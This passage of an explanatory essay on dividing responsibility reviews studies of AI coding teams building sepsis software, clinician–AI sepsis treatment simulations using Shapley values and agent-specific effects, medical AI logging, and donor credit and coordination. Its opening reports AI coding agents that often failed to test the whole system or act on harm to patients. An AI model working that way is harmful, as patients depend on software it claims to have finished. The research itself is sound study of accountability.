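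Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped with most models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

To find out why, they had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, before and after adjusting for these three behaviors.

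| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after adjustment | Explained by the three behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 12.0 points | 62% |

The safety lead seems to have worked mostly by getting someone to test the whole system and act on the results. The document had a separate effect, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to individual coders making more cautious decisions.

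The evidence that a lead helps is stronger than the evidence about why it does. The researchers chose which teams had a lead but did not control which runs included testing, and those runs may have differed in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

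All eight coders had tools to edit the shared files, whether or not one of them was the lead. If any of them could have fixed the sepsis software alone, a Shapley value based only on who could have prevented the failure would give each coder an eighth of the blame in either case. Under a due-care baseline, however, a lead assigned to check the complete system would bear all the blame, because a careful lead would have caught the fault, while the other coders could have done their own narrow tasks carefully without finding it.

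Srinivasan and colleagues also told every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem they saw. This did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task.

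## A clinician and an AI adviser treating sepsis

Comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened is harder when one party's action changes how the others behave later. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Agent-Specific Effects*, using a simulated intensive-care patient whom an AI system and a clinician treat for sepsis over up to 20 rounds. In each round, the AI recommends one of the eight possible combinations of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The clinician either accepts the recommendation or overrides it with another treatment. The treatment changes the patient's condition, on which the AI bases its next recommendation. Treatment succeeds if the patient leaves hospital early or is still alive after 20 rounds.

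To give the clinician and the AI a reason to disagree, the researchers trained the AI on a version of the simulator in which antibiotics work better and vasopressors worse than they should. As a result, the AI recommends vasopressors less often than the clinician would. A separate setting controls how much the clinician trusts the AI, and a clinician with more trust overrides it less often.

Suppose the patient dies. The total counterfactual effect of a different recommendation is the chance that the patient would have survived if the AI had made it, given everything in the patient's record. This chance can be high even if the other treatment was no better for the patient, because recommending it might have prompted the clinician to step in and choose something better than either. A high figure therefore may not mean that the AI should have recommended the other treatment.

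### Three versions of the same two days

In an invented two-day case, the AI recommends antibiotics on both days, the clinician accepts both times, and the patient dies. If the AI had recommended ventilation on the first day, the clinician would have accepted that too. The patient would then have looked worse on the second day, and the clinician would have overridden the AI and added vasopressors. The patient's chance of survival would have been 0.9, which is the total effect of changing the first recommendation.

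An agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that travels through the later behavior of chosen agents. To find the clinician-specific effect, investigators would:

1. work out what the clinician would have done on each day if the AI had recommended ventilation
2. put the AI's actual recommendations back
3. have the clinician act as in step 1 anyway, and estimate the patient's chance of survival

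| | What happened | AI recommends ventilation first | Clinician-specific version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, day 1 | antibiotics | ventilation | antibiotics |
| Clinician, day 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Patient, day 2 | looks stable | looks worse | looks stable |
| Recommendation, day 2 | antibiotics | antibiotics | antibiotics |
| Clinician, day 2 | accepts | adds vasopressors | adds vasopressors |
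| Chance of survival | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The clinician-specific effect is 0.8. Ventilation would have helped mainly by making the patient look ill enough for the clinician to intervene. If the clinician accepted every recommendation, the clinician-specific effect would be 0, however good ventilation was for the patient.

The last column isolates one route by having the clinician respond to a decline that has not occurred, which would never happen in practice. An older method, the path-specific effect, compares only two scenarios and fails in this example. It keeps the patient's second-day condition as recorded, so the clinician sees nothing new and the effect is 0. Letting the condition change fixes this, but the method can then give a nonzero effect through a clinician who never overrides anything.

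### Splitting the effect between the agents and the patient

A second paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the whole effect. It first calculates the effect of letting all the agents respond as they would have to the alternative treatment, while leaving the original treatment in place. In the two-day case this gives 0.8, since the AI would have recommended antibiotics on the second day anyway. The remaining 0.1 is the effect through the environment, here the patient's body.

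This split counts the agents first and the environment second. Suppose ventilation on the first day would not have saved the patient if the clinician had still accepted antibiotics on the second. Counting the environment first would then give it 0 and the agents 0.9. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which would give the agents 0.85 and the environment 0.05. The facts of the case don't favor any of these splits over the others.

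The Shapley value divides the agents' part of the effect among them. It uses v(S), the effect when the members of S respond as they would have and everyone else repeats their recorded actions. Suppose that in a longer case the clinician's responses alone produce an effect of 0.3, the AI's alone 0.1, and both together 0.8. Each agent's share is the average of the effect its responses have alone and the effect they add to the other agent's. The clinician's share is therefore (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5, and the AI's is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3.

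In the paper's main example, the clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation in round 10, and the treatment later fails. With vasopressors instead of ventilation, it would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this 0.82, 0.446 comes from the change's effect on the patient's condition and 0.374 from its effect on later decisions. The AI accounts for about 0.22 of that 0.374 and the clinician for about 0.16.

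Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these figures to refine how blame is assigned. A clinician should be able to predict how a patient will react to a drug, but perhaps not how a new version of an AI system will behave. If the AI's part is left out, the clinician would bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision.

The other 26.5 per cent measures how much the AI's later recommendations would have helped if the clinician had chosen differently, and it does not automatically become the AI's fault. The method also explains only one decision at a time. If the AI had recommended vasopressors in round 10 and the clinician had accepted, the patient would have received the same treatment, with the same effect of 0.82. The two decisions together would then account for 1.64 deaths, so the double counting that affects counterfactual impact remains.

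An experiment with two simulated robots that deliver objects on instructions from a language model shows another difficulty. The researchers made one robot pick up a different object. The language model changed its later instructions in response, but the model's share of the effect was zero because it could not move anything itself.

An AI that only gives advice would be in the same position. If a clinician has to order every treatment, a changed recommendation can affect the patient only through the clinician's orders, which the calculation already attributes to the clinician. The AI's share of the agents' part would be zero even if the clinician copied every recommendation. In the sepsis simulator, the AI gets a share only because its recommendation takes effect unless the clinician overrides it. Requiring the clinician to confirm each treatment with a click could therefore shift the AI's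 entire share to the clinician without changing any patient's care.

### Results from the simulated patients

In the first study, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 100 failed treatments at each level of trust. They tested every alternative action and kept the 9,197 alternatives with a total effect of at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40 per cent of the selected changes to the AI's actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, an investigator who looked only at the total effect would have seen a large mistake by the AI, although most of the effect came from how the clinician would have reacted. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero at full trust.

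The second study used 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect of the clinician and the AI, but the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects did not, with discrepancies of up to 95 per cent. The clinician's share again fell as trust rose.

The 40 per cent figure applies only to changes that would probably have saved a patient who died, so it doesn't describe ordinary recommendations. The clinician was a program with a fixed tendency to override the AI, whereas a real clinician's trust would vary with the patient, the time of day and the AI's recent mistakes.

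A deeper problem is that no amount of data can show what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. Suppose a patient died, and that 50 per cent of patients survive with the treatment this patient received and 80 per cent with the alternative. These rates fit at least two accounts. If everyone who survives with the first treatment would also survive with the alternative, the alternative would save 30 of every 50 patients who die, so this patient would have had a 60 per cent chance of surviving. But the alternative might instead save all 50 and kill 20 of the 50 who survive with the first treatment, in which case this patient would certainly have lived.

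Both studies get a single answer by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that the possible outcomes can be ordered so that luck which raises the outcome under one treatment never lowers it under another. If survival ranks above death, the assumption gives the 60 per cent answer. The researchers did not know the correct order for the sepsis simulator, so they chose one and repeated the analysis with five random alternatives, which produced similar trends. In a simpler simulation with a known answer, a wrong order sometimes caused large errors. The trends therefore deserve more confidence than a specific figure such as 73.5 per cent for one clinician.

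*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates ranges instead. The ranges allow for different causal models and for errors in estimating the survival rates, although the method still needs some assumptions to keep them from becoming uselessly wide. In the example above, uncertainty about the causal model alone gives a range of 60 to 100 per cent. If the alternative's survival rate could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent, the range widens to 40 to 100 per cent. In the first situation, but not the second, a court could find that the alternative would more likely than not have saved the patient.

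### What each party should have known

Causal shares can penalise people for being active. In the simulation, a clinician who often overrides the AI accounts for more of the effect than one who always accepts its advice, whether or not the overrides are reasonable. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) makes this objection to Shapley values and similar measures. These measures can assign the most blame to whoever contributes most, and they use real-world probabilities rather than what each party ought to have known.

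They propose a different rule for systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human. An error is avoidable if the human would have decided correctly, and inevitable if the human would have made the same mistake.

| Type of error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking for help |
| Inevitable, and the AI asked for help | The human |
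| Inevitable, and the AI did not ask | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking for help |

In the last row, the AI is responsible for failing to ask, even though asking would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues justify this by arguing that a responsible AI system should always consider whether a human might help.

A test of the rule used a set of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as normal or showing pneumonia. A weaker image-recognition model stood in for the AI and a stronger one for the doctor. On a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, the combined system scored 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the stronger model alone. The combined system made 158 errors. Asking for help would have prevented 73 of them. The other 85 were inevitable, and the AI had asked for help with only two of those. The rule therefore holds the AI and its designer responsible for 156 errors.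 Judging by counterfactual impact would make them responsible for only the 73 avoidable ones.

In the 83 inevitable errors where the AI did not ask for help, the doctor would have made the same mistake. These cases therefore resemble the model release that nine other groups were ready to carry out. The Shapley value assigns the doctor half of each error if the doctor counts as a player, even though the doctor never saw the images. If the doctor is left out, the AI's side is responsible for all 83, as it is under the new rule.

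The objection about knowledge is weaker against Friedenberg and Halpern's use of the Shapley value, which can start from the beliefs each party should have had. Agent-specific effects are more vulnerable because they describe what would have happened whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

The new rule creates its own awkward incentive, because a designer could escape all responsibility by having the AI ask for help with every image. Every remaining error would then be the doctor's. The rule also gives no percentages for the AI and its designer, and Qi and colleagues leave sequences of decisions, such as a course of sepsis treatment, for later work.

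### Alternatives that nobody could have taken

Asking a human for help is useful only if the human can act. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) gives the example of an automated system that shows an alarm but leaves the operator too little time to abort. A standard causal model can still calculate that aborting would have prevented the harm, which may lead people to blame the operator for not doing something that was impossible in the time available.

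They would count an alternative only if the party could have reached it through a series of actions. Each action must be within the party's control, allowed by the rules given what the party could see, and possible with the time and other resources left. Several parties may be able to do together what none could do alone. For example, if a system pauses only when three of five people approve, no single person could have paused it, but any three could have while the request was open.

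Switching the sepsis patient to vasopressors in round 10 would count only if the clinician had the authority to prescribe them, the ward had them and there was time. If a senior doctor also had to agree, and neither doctor acted, they would be like the two campers, neither of whom could have saved the lodge alone.

Finding a feasible series of actions can be computationally hard, but checking a proposed one is easy. An investigator who believes the clinician could have saved the patient could therefore be expected to list the steps that would have done so.

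This limit could wrongly excuse whoever created the constraint. A hospital that gives one clinician 40 patients has made careful checking impossible, much as the car owner with worn tyres made braking useless. Chakraborty and colleagues respond to the alarm example by asking what made the response time so short. In a hospital, investigators would need to add the managers as players, with adequate staffing as their baseline.

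### What a hospital would have to record

None of these methods can give a reliable answer from a medical chart that records only the final treatment. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no widely adopted standard for recording each use of AI in clinical care. It proposes one called MedLog, which creates a record every time a model runs. Its nine fields cover the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the output, the outcome, any feedback, internal material such as reasoning traces, and technical details such as the time.

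The table lists what a hospital would need after a death like the one in the simulation.

| Record | What investigators need it for |
|---|---|
| Exact AI version, every input and every recommendation | Rerunning the AI on a patient whose condition had developed differently |
| What the clinician saw and when, each acceptance or override, and what happens if the clinician does nothing | Separating the clinician's decisions from the AI's |
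| Treatments given and measurements taken, with times | Reconstructing the patient's condition in each round |
| Similar patients' treatment and results, and clinicians' responses to other recommendations | Estimating how the patient and the clinician would have reacted |
| Requests for human review, the rule that triggers them, and warnings about known errors | Judging what each party should have known |
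| Authority to prescribe, workload, supplies and time available | Ruling out alternatives that nobody could have taken |

MedLog covers most of the first three rows, but none of its fields is meant for workload, supplies or authority. It also makes the internal material optional and lets hospitals save detailed traces for only a sample of cases. That is enough to monitor average performance, but an investigator needs the complete record of the case that went wrong.

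Investigators can repeat the AI's part of the decision more easily than the clinician's, but the AI's answers may vary between runs. In a San Diego trial of MedLog, a language model answered the same questions about sepsis patients several times. Its answers agreed 95.4 per cent of the time overall, but only 88.4 per cent on whether a patient had severe sepsis. Investigators would have to run such a model repeatedly and average the results.

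Nobody can rerun a clinician's decision to see what they would have done with different advice. In an intensive-care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues found that 74 per cent of alarms for circulatory failure were followed within four hours by a test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, compared with 60 per cent of randomly chosen periods. They warn that the alarms may not have caused the extra tests, because the doctors could have noticed the same decline independently. Estimating the clinician-specific effect requires knowing which explanation is right. Records of ordinary care cannot settle this, but randomly delaying some low-risk alarms would help.

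Logs can also change what a hospital should have known. The Bern records showed that the AI's estimate of a patient's risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest lactate result grew older, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor who trusted a low score before that discovery made an understandable mistake. If the hospital then left the system unchanged and didn't warn its doctors, it would bear much more of the blame for the next such mistake.

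## Two donors deciding between joint and separate projects

Hospitals and courts assess harm that has already happened, but donors have to decide before there is any result to divide. Some donors use the same measures to choose where to give. Sempere recommends the Shapley value for this, using an example from Rohin Shah. Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, so they can fund it only together. Projects Q and R each cost $1,000 and do 10 units of good, so Alice could fund one and Bob the other.

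If both donors give to P, the project would have failed without each one's donation, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15. These impacts add up to 30, twice the good that P does. The Shapley value of each donor's contribution is 7.5, half of P's total.

| Arrangement | Total good | Each donor's counterfactual impact | Each donor's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fund P | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
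| Alice funds Q, Bob funds R | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The separate projects do 5 more units of good in total. But donors who want the largest counterfactual impact would prefer the joint project, P, where each can claim 15 units instead of 10. Shapley values correctly rank the separate projects higher.

Charities that recruit donors can count the same money several times in this way. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) compares the problem to the World Health Organization's estimates of deaths in the 1990s. Separate groups estimated the deaths from separate diseases, and a staff member found that the estimates for the four biggest killers in one country added up to more than its total deaths. In Joey's charity example, four organisations each spend $500 to win over the same person, who then gives $1,000. Each reports raising two dollars for every dollar spent, although together they spent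 $2,000 to raise $1,000. If all four were necessary, an equal split would credit each with $250, half of what it spent.

### Drawing in and displacing other funders' money

The counterfactual figures become more complicated when one funder's gift changes what another does. In *Revisiting leverage* (2018), GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors, calls those charities' influence on other people's spending "leverage". It uses "funging", from "fungibility", for cases where a charity's spending crowds out money that others would have provided.

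Sempere's figures for both cases come from John Halstead's post *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, which credits the ideas to James Snowden. In the leverage case, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. In the funging case, AMF again spends $1 million, but without it the British aid department DFID would have put $500,000 into the nets. DFID instead spends that money on something half as valuable. The table measures everything by the value of bed nets.

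| | AMF draws in the Gates Foundation | AMF displaces DFID |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by AMF alone | $1 million | $1 million |
| Good done by the other funder alone | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Good done by both | $1.4 million | $1.25 million |
| Counterfactual impact of AMF | $1.2 million | $750,000 |
| Counterfactual impact of the other funder | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Shapley value of AMF | $1.1 million | $875,000 |
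| Shapley value of the other funder | $300,000 | $375,000 |

The counterfactual impacts add up to more than the actual total in the first case ($1.6 million) and less in the second ($1 million). The Shapley values add up to the actual total in both.

For its own decision, though, AMF should use its counterfactual impact. Suppose that in the first case AMF could spend its million on another project worth $1.15 million that the Gates Foundation would not join. Together with the $200,000 from the Gates Foundation's other project, the total would be $1.35 million, which is less than the $1.4 million from the nets. AMF would correctly choose the nets if it compared the $1.15 million with its counterfactual impact of $1.2 million, but it would choose the worse project if it used its Shapley value of $1.1 million.

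In its early years, GiveWell counted every dollar of a programme's cost equally, whoever paid it. By 2018, GiveWell explains, it was estimating how likely a charity was to change what governments and aid agencies spent, and how much good they would otherwise have done with the money. It guessed that governments' alternative spending would do about 75 per cent as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. In later work on preventive malaria medicine, GiveWell describes using a best guess, such as 20 per cent, for the chance that its grant displaces another funder's money (known as "funging"), and publishing a range because the figure is so uncertain. If a $1 million grant has a 20 per cent chance of displacing another funder's $1 million, and the displaced money does half as much good elsewhere, the grant's expected impact is equivalent to $900,000 of extra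 spending on the programme.

Abraham Rowe (2025) argues in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* that, for anyone who influences other people's giving, where the money would otherwise have gone can matter more than the quality of the charity that receives it. For example, moving $1 million from a charity that does 8 units of good per dollar to one that does 10 gains 2 million units. Moving it from a charity that does 1 unit per dollar to one that does 6 gains 5 million, even though the money ends up at a less effective charity.

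Small donors can displace large ones too. In 2026, GiveWell made its largest grant so far, for AMF bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, $57.9 million came from donations to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund and about $218 million from its other funds and the large funder Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving paid its share from its yearly budget for GiveWell's recommendations, which it had just raised from $175 million to $1 billion. If this flexible money would have covered the whole grant, someone who gave $1,000 to the Top Charities Fund freed $1,000 for another grant, on average one about six times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, rather than adding $1,000 worth of nets. The donor can fairly take some credit for the nets, but their counterfactual impact comes from the other grant.

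### Testing the argument for Shapley values

Sempere claims that if every donor maximises their own Shapley value per dollar, the total good done will be as large as possible. This goes further than claiming that Shapley values divide credit well. The informal proof treats each dollar as a separate donor. Dollars go first to the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar, then to the next best, and so on, which makes the best use of the money. Sempere then argues that donors with larger budgets would produce the same distribution, because the Shapley value does not depend on who gives first.

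The proof assumes that a project has a fixed Shapley value per dollar, but in a joint project the value of Alice's dollars depends on where Bob's go. Suppose P does 30 units of good instead of 15. Both donors should now fund it, and each would have a Shapley value of 15. But if Bob is funding R, Alice gets 0 from paying for half of P and 10 from funding Q, so she funds Q. If Alice is funding Q, Bob funds R for the same reason. They do 20 units of good when they could have done 30, and neither can increase their own Shapley value by switching alone.

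The proof also requires v(S), the good that group S would do without the others, to include other projects the group could do instead. Suppose a project worth 10 units of good needs both Alice and Bob, and Alice could do 6 units by herself. If v covers only the joint project, her share is 5, so she leaves to work alone and 4 units are lost. If v(S) is instead the most good that S could do on any project, it is 6 for Alice alone, 0 for Bob alone and 10 for the pair. Alice's share is then 8 and Bob's is 2, so Alice stays.

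With this definition, a version of Sempere's claim is true. A newcomer to any group adds at least what they could have done alone, because the newcomer and the group could always work separately. Each person's Shapley value is therefore at least what they could achieve alone, and nobody has a reason to abandon the best plan.

But anyone who can work out v for the whole group has already found the best plan, and people with the same goal could follow it. A split of 6.1 and 3.9 would keep Alice in the project just as well as 8 and 2. The Shapley value therefore doesn't help them choose a project. It may still help a funder decide afterwards whose work to expand, because an arbitrary split could make one contributor look far more productive than the others.

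### Why both arrangements are stable

If Bob's gift stays the same whatever Alice does, her choice of project can't change what would have happened without her, so she maximises her counterfactual impact by maximising the total, given Bob's choice. The table shows that total for each combination of choices.

| | Bob gives to P | Bob funds R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds Q | 10 | 20 |

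If Bob gives to P, Alice does more good by joining him. If Bob funds R, she does more good by funding Q. The same is true for Bob, so both the joint project and the separate projects are stable, meaning that neither donor can improve the result by changing only their own choice. The best arrangement is always stable in this sense, but some worse ones are too. The donors therefore face a coordination problem, because they can get stuck in a worse arrangement.

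Alice doesn't know what Bob will do. Giving to P adds 15 units if he also gives to P and nothing otherwise, while giving to Q always adds 10. She should choose P only if she thinks Bob is more than two thirds likely to give to it. In a larger example from Sempere, twenty people can do 100 units of good together if all of them take part, or 10 units each on their own projects. Joining makes sense for each person only if the chance that all nineteen others will join is more than 10 per cent. If the others decide independently, each must be at least about 89 per cent likely to join.

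Shah raised the two-donor example in reply to Halstead, who answered that Alice would maximise her counterfactual impact by talking to Bob. Persuading him that they should fund separate projects would raise the total from 15 to 20. Another commenter asked whether Alice had overlooked the harm of drawing Bob into a worse project. If Bob would have funded R without her, joining him at P adds only 5, while funding Q would add 10. This is another case of leverage, in which Alice draws the other funder's money away from a better use.

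Shah agreed that a perfect calculation of counterfactual impact would give the right answer, but doubted that organisations made such calculations, since they tended to leave out the possibility that everyone involved could spend their money elsewhere. If Shah is right, organisations should include that possibility in their estimates, and switching to Shapley values is only a rough substitute for doing so.

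### When one donor has already paid

Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards P and cannot get it back. Alice can complete P, for a total of 15 units of good, or fund Q, for a total of 10. Her Shapley value would be 7.5 for P and 10 for Q. If she maximises her Shapley value, she funds Q, Bob's money achieves nothing, and the total is 5 units lower. Parfit's rescuers faced the same problem when they compared shares.

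David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord to use Shapley values only while other people's decisions are still "live". Bob has already paid, so his payment is treated as fixed and Alice is the only player. Her Shapley value then equals her counterfactual impact, so she compares 15 with 10 and completes P. Ord would treat Bob the same way if Bob had not yet paid but was certain to support P for family reasons.

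Some defenders of the Shapley value regard this as the correct way to apply it rather than an exception. Either way, the result depends on first deciding who still has a choice. Alice cannot use the Shapley value to decide that, and once she has decided, she needs only the counterfactual comparison.

Bob can still count as a player when he and Alice divide the credit afterwards. Sempere imagines an Alice who waits until Bob has paid and then claims all 15 units, treating him as a "sucker". If they split the credit equally, she has no reason to wait.

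But if Alice always completes whatever Bob has started, Bob can control her money by paying first. Suppose they face the same choice every year and Bob prefers P for personal reasons. If Alice always follows him, they do 15 units of good a year. If she funds Q anyway, the total falls to 10 in the first year. If this persuades Bob to fund R from then on, the total rises to 20, and the second year makes up for the loss in the first. Manheim similarly argues that large donors can rarely treat other funders' decisions as fixed, because those funders will respond the next time. Alice can account for this by comparing the effects of her policy over several years instead of those of a single gift.

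### Whether the impacts were ever meant to add up

Halstead denies that double counting shows a flaw in counterfactual impact. In one example, Victoria learns about effective giving through Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. She then gives $1 million to charities recommended by Animal Charity Evaluators. If all three were necessary for the donation, each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. Their joint impact is also $1 million, although the individual figures add up to $3 million. Each individual figure is the difference between the actual world and one in which only that party is missing, while the joint figure is the difference when all three are missing. Halstead concludes that the mistake is adding the individual figures.

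This is a good defense of the measure, but people often need to add impacts up. A foundation that receives reports from all three would want to know how much they achieved together, and it can't work that out from their individual impacts. Sempere replies that counterfactual impact is well defined but unsuitable for assigning impact to the members of a group.

Halstead also argues that sharing credit makes voting look pointless. Suppose 10 million people vote for a politician whose victory would be worth $10 billion, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote. The expected value of a vote is then $10,000. (Halstead gives $1,000, after switching to a chance of one in ten million.) If these voters share the credit equally, each gets $1,000, and multiplying that by the chance of being decisive gives a tenth of a cent.

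A commenter replied that this discounts the vote twice, because the Shapley value already divides the benefit among the voters and shouldn't also be multiplied by the chance of being decisive. Without the second discount, the vote still looks worthwhile. But each voter would also get a share of about $1,000 in a landslide, when one more vote would change nothing. So the Shapley value can overstate the reasons for voting as well as understate them.

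Halstead's simplest case has a clearer answer. A billion people have contributed equally to a project worth $1 billion, which will succeed only if someone takes one more action costing $2. A person who counts only a one-billionth share of the benefit would value the action at $1 and not take it, so the world would lose $1 billion to save $2.

### Three vaccines and the case for cooperation

Manheim argues that thinking only about counterfactual impact makes donors less cooperative. Several Western Covid-19 vaccines, including those from AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna, won approval around the end of 2020. If any one of them had not existed, the others would still have been available, so in hindsight each seems to have had almost no counterfactual impact.

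Manheim also considers the decision in advance, when three teams each have an independent 50 per cent chance of developing a vaccine. Each team has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed, so that is its counterfactual contribution if the other two go ahead. The three contributions add up to 37.5 per cent, but the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5 per cent. Manheim fears that funders who reason this way will invest too little.

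A commenter replied that 12.5 per cent is right only if the other two teams are certain to try. In the commenter's example, a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2.

| Teams that try | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The third team would add 1 unit of benefit at a cost of 2, so it should stay out. But its Shapley share of the benefit would be 7/3 (about 2.3), which is more than its cost, so a team that compared the two would join and reduce the net benefit. Counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer here if the teams know one another's plans. If each wrongly assumes that the other two will go ahead, all three stay out and nobody develops a vaccine.

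The commenter thought that teams with the same goal should talk to each other and agree how many will try. Manheim accepted that this works for people who are already cooperating, but pointed out that most governments and foundations are outside the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Some members talk about "non-EA money" and prefer that others pay for a project so that their own funds remain available. Manheim considers this uncooperative and thinks it could damage relations with funders who share most of the movement's goals.

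That criticism applies to some funging calculations more than others. If DFID's displaced $500,000 did as much good elsewhere as it would have done on nets, AMF's counterfactual impact would be the full $1 million, and no good would be lost by displacing DFID. Only a donor who thinks other funders will waste their money has a strong reason to make them pay for the good projects in its place. Sometimes this belief is correct, but it's easy to be too quick to believe it about outsiders.

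Manheim also objects to donors who say they saved a life for $5,000 without mentioning the people who collected the malaria data, distributed the bed net or slept under it. In Sempere's example, a charity, GiveWell, the philosopher Peter Singer and a $5,000 donor were all necessary to save a life. The donor's Shapley value, or share of the credit, is then a quarter of a life, so a whole life costs $20,000. That price is correct if each of the four must spend another $5,000 to save another life. If the other three have already done their work and can serve one more donor at no extra cost, the next $5,000 saves a whole life.

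In a later exchange, Manheim accepted that the Shapley value was the wrong tool for the problem, but said that telling people to estimate counterfactuals better did not explain how to cooperate. Under a rule the philosopher Donald Regan proposed in 1980, each person finds out who is willing to cooperate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given what people outside it will do. Regan's rule handles both versions of the two-donor example. If Bob is willing to cooperate, Alice funds Q and he funds R. If he has already paid for P, she funds P too.

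### Projects with a tipping point

Estimating what another donation would add is particularly hard when a project achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise charity evaluators for predicting the effect of the next dollar from the effect of the last. They describe a farmer who needs to move lumps of hardened magma too heavy for one person. Her first worker moves nothing. If she assumes that a second would also move nothing, she never hires the worker who would make the job possible.

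Côté and Steuwer think the Shapley value handles such cases in principle because it depends on what whole groups can do. But the farmer only needs to know that two people can move a lump. That fact is part of v, so she can hire both without dividing the credit between them.

Shapley values are harder to calculate for charities that campaign against harmful customs. Families may follow a custom such as footbinding because everyone else does, and the custom can collapse quickly once enough families stop. Nobody knows in advance how many is enough, so Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors usually lack the information they need for the calculation.

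A donor can still make a rough counterfactual estimate. Suppose a custom will end when some number of villages between 1 and 100 abandon it, each number is equally likely, and ending the custom is worth 1,000 units. The first village has a 1 per cent chance of being decisive, so persuading it is worth 10 units. If 90 villages have abandoned the custom and it still hasn't ended, the next has a 10 per cent chance, so persuading it is worth 100 units. An equal split among all 100 villages would credit each with 10 units, and a donor who relied on that figure might stop just before the campaign was likely to succeed. Both the counterfactual estimate and any Shapley value based on the same guess about the tipping point are only as good as that guess.

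### Credit for work that was not needed

Even when the question is only who deserves credit, the Shapley value can reward duplication. Suppose someone starts an exact copy of AMF and competes for the same donors. AMF could have used all the money itself to do 100 units of good, but running two offices reduces the total to 95. The copy's founder therefore has a counterfactual impact of −5. If the two charities are the players, either alone would produce 100 units and both together produce 95, so the Shapley value of each is 47.5.

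The copy gets this credit because the calculation gives equal weight to a world in which AMF did nothing. That world isn't a realistic alternative, because AMF was already distributing nets. A funder who rewarded founders according to their Shapley values would encourage more copies. However, the new charity does have a positive counterfactual impact if it can reach donors who would never have given to AMF, or if competition makes both charities better.

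The Shapley value also doesn't account for effort. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, describes a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. In one version, Peter tells Anna about the project, and she provides all the money and does all the work. In another, Pamela tells Anna about it, and they each provide $500 and 50 hours. If both people were necessary in each version, Peter and Pamela each get half the credit, even though Peter only told Anna about the project. Weighting the shares by effort would distinguish between them, as fault weights did for the Tesla jury, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

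These are reasons to keep credit separate from the decision about what to do next. When choosing a project, a donor should ask how much more good will happen if they fund it. When rewarding past work, a funder may also want to encourage honesty, effort and early commitment. An efficient division of credit helps here because nobody can claim the same success twice.

### GiveWell's dilemma

When donors disagree about how much a charity needs, telling one another their plans can put them at a disadvantage. Holden Karnofsky described the problem in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* in December 2014. Two donors are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan first can give nothing and spend the money elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. Karnofsky's ideal solution is for them to be honest and each pay half.

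GiveWell faced this problem because it advised Good Ventures, a foundation whose giving exceeded the total GiveWell expected from individual donors. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of the year and topped up each charity to GiveWell's target, an individual's choice of charity would have made no difference. GiveWell therefore had Good Ventures announce its grants first.

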